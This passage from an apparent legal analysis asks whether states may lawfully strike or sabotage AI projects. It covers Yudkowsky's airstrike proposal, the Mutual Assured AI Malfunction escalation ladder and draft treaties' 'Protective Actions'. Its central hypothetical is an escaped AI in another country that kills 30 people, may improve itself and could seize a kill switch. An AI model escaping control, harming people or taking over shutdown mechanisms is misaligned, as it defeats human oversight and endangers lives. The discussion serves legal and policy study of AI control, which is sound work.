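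The stronger view is that necessity cannot excuse a missile strike. Article 51 would mean little if a state that had suffered no armed attack could bomb another state by calling the situation an emergency. Governments also have reason to fear abuse, since Germany pleaded necessity when it invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. A remote operation that only switches machines off avoids most of these objections.

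### Proposals to stop AI projects by force

Some writers on AI think states should be ready to use force before anyone has built a dangerous system. In TIME on March 29, 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He thought the six-month pause requested in a recent open letter was far too little, because he expected a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. He wrote that if a country that had not joined the ban was assembling a large cluster of AI chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By "rogue" he meant a data center that defied the ban, not one that hosted an escaped AI.

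Over the next two days, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if a nuclear-armed country threatened to retaliate, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He was not proposing that they use nuclear weapons first. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only their signatories and called his proposal "extraordinary", but cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. Osirak shows that such a strike can happen, but it is poor evidence that the law permits one, because the Security Council condemned the attack.

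Announcing the policy could be unlawful. Article 2(4) of the Charter bans threats as well as force, and the International Court of Justice explained in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force would be. Yudkowsky's reason for a clear warning makes strategic sense, but the warning would need the same legal basis as the airstrike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also rely on deterrence, but between rival powers. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a state racing to build it endangers its rivals, because the state might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. They therefore expect the rivals to sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists.

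Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers and then wider hostilities. They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyber tools to avoid resorting to them. They also recommend inspections and remote sites for large data centers. Their argument is about what states will do to survive, which is a different question from what they may lawfully do.

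Two draft treaties provide for the use of force. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is meant as an illustration, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt must cover every country because any country could build the system that causes extinction.

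Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Article XII of each allows "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military means. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publicly explain its target and when it will stop, and the treaty's executive council reviews the action.

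Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave such actions unmentioned. They prefer to spell them out because a clear rule deters better and can include limits against misuse. This is a reasonable argument for states that have accepted the rule, but it is not a reason to apply the rule to other states.

### Whether a treaty could authorize a strike on an outsider

Suppose V belongs to such a treaty and H has never joined. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Under both drafts, the parties would promise one another not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but H would have made no such promise and could still treat the strike as an attack on its territory.

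The treaty could not override the ban on force either. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. Most lawyers also regard at least the ban on aggression as peremptory, meaning that states cannot contract out of it. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory rule is void.

To solve this, both drafts cite Article 51 and assert that self-defense may require pre-emptive action. But an illegal training run is not an armed attack, and an agreement among the parties cannot change what the Charter means for other states. The drafts would also permit force before an attack was imminent under any of the main tests for imminence. If nearly every state joined the treaty and acted on it for years, a new customary rule might form, though states that had objected throughout could remain exempt unless the rule had become peremptory.

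The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not supply a legal ground other than self-defense. Chapter VII of the Charter gives enforcement powers to the Security Council, not to a coalition. The other precedents are better evidence that powerful states are prepared to attack facilities abroad than that they have a right to. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged Stuxnet. They defended their June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as self-defense, but many governments condemned the strikes. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they relied on earlier Council resolutions, but Russia and China denied that the Council had authorized the bombing.

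A treaty could provide stronger grounds for using force against its own members, because joining could count as advance consent. The Burundi case suggests that such consent may fail when a government withdraws it in a crisis. Both drafts keep states exposed to Protective Actions even after they leave the treaty. Such lasting obligations are not unusual in themselves, since investment treaties often protect existing investors for years after the treaties end, but a court would probably be much more reluctant to find that a state had permanently agreed to let others bomb it.

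The soundest way to bind states outside the treaty would be a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII. The Council could impose the treaty's limits on every state, much as it imposed duties concerning weapons of mass destruction in 2004, and could separately authorize force against violators. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* creates an executive council with the same five permanent members as the Security Council and ten elected ones, but it decides most matters by majority without a veto. That would make decisions easier, but it would not give the new body the Security Council's powers. Any of the five permanent members could still veto the Chapter VII resolution.

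### An AI that nobody controls

These proposals mainly address people who are building a dangerous AI, but V's problem is an AI that has already escaped. A government with a forbidden project can respond to sanctions, accept inspectors or abandon the project because it fears sabotage. The AI in H may not respond to threats at all, although H's government might. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may be unable to regain control if one powerful AI gets loose, so the deterrence they propose has to work before the escape.

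The two cases also raise different legal problems, so a treaty that solved one would not automatically solve the other. When a state runs a forbidden project, V knows whose conduct it is but usually cannot point to an armed attack. After the deadly outage, the deaths are clear, but V may not be able to name anyone whose attack it was.

The two drafts might not cover the AI in H. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and killing 30 people does not prove that an AI can do this. That draft's computing limits apply to training, while V's AI is already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement focuses on preventing training and that controls on running AI systems would have to be more invasive.

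That could change quickly if the AI began to improve itself. The draft that accompanies the book limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. If the AI's 2,000 accelerators were as fast as Nvidia's H100 chip and ran at half their maximum speed, they would pass that limit in about 28 hours and reach the limit for training a new model in about 12 days. Members could then treat the AI's activity as forbidden development, but they would still need a lawful basis for force if H was not a member.

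Monitoring would help V more than the clauses on force would. Both drafts require inspectors to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so a member with a campus of 40,000 accelerators would have to declare it. Inspectors might notice the AI before it attacked anyone, and V would know whom to contact. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters to discourage withdrawal from the agreement.

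If H had agreed to a similar switch, V could use it after a refusal at hour 24 without firing a missile. The switch would have to work on small groups of machines, or it would shut down all 40,000 accelerators. H would also have to trust V not to use it in an ordinary dispute, and both states would have to keep the AI from taking control of the switch.
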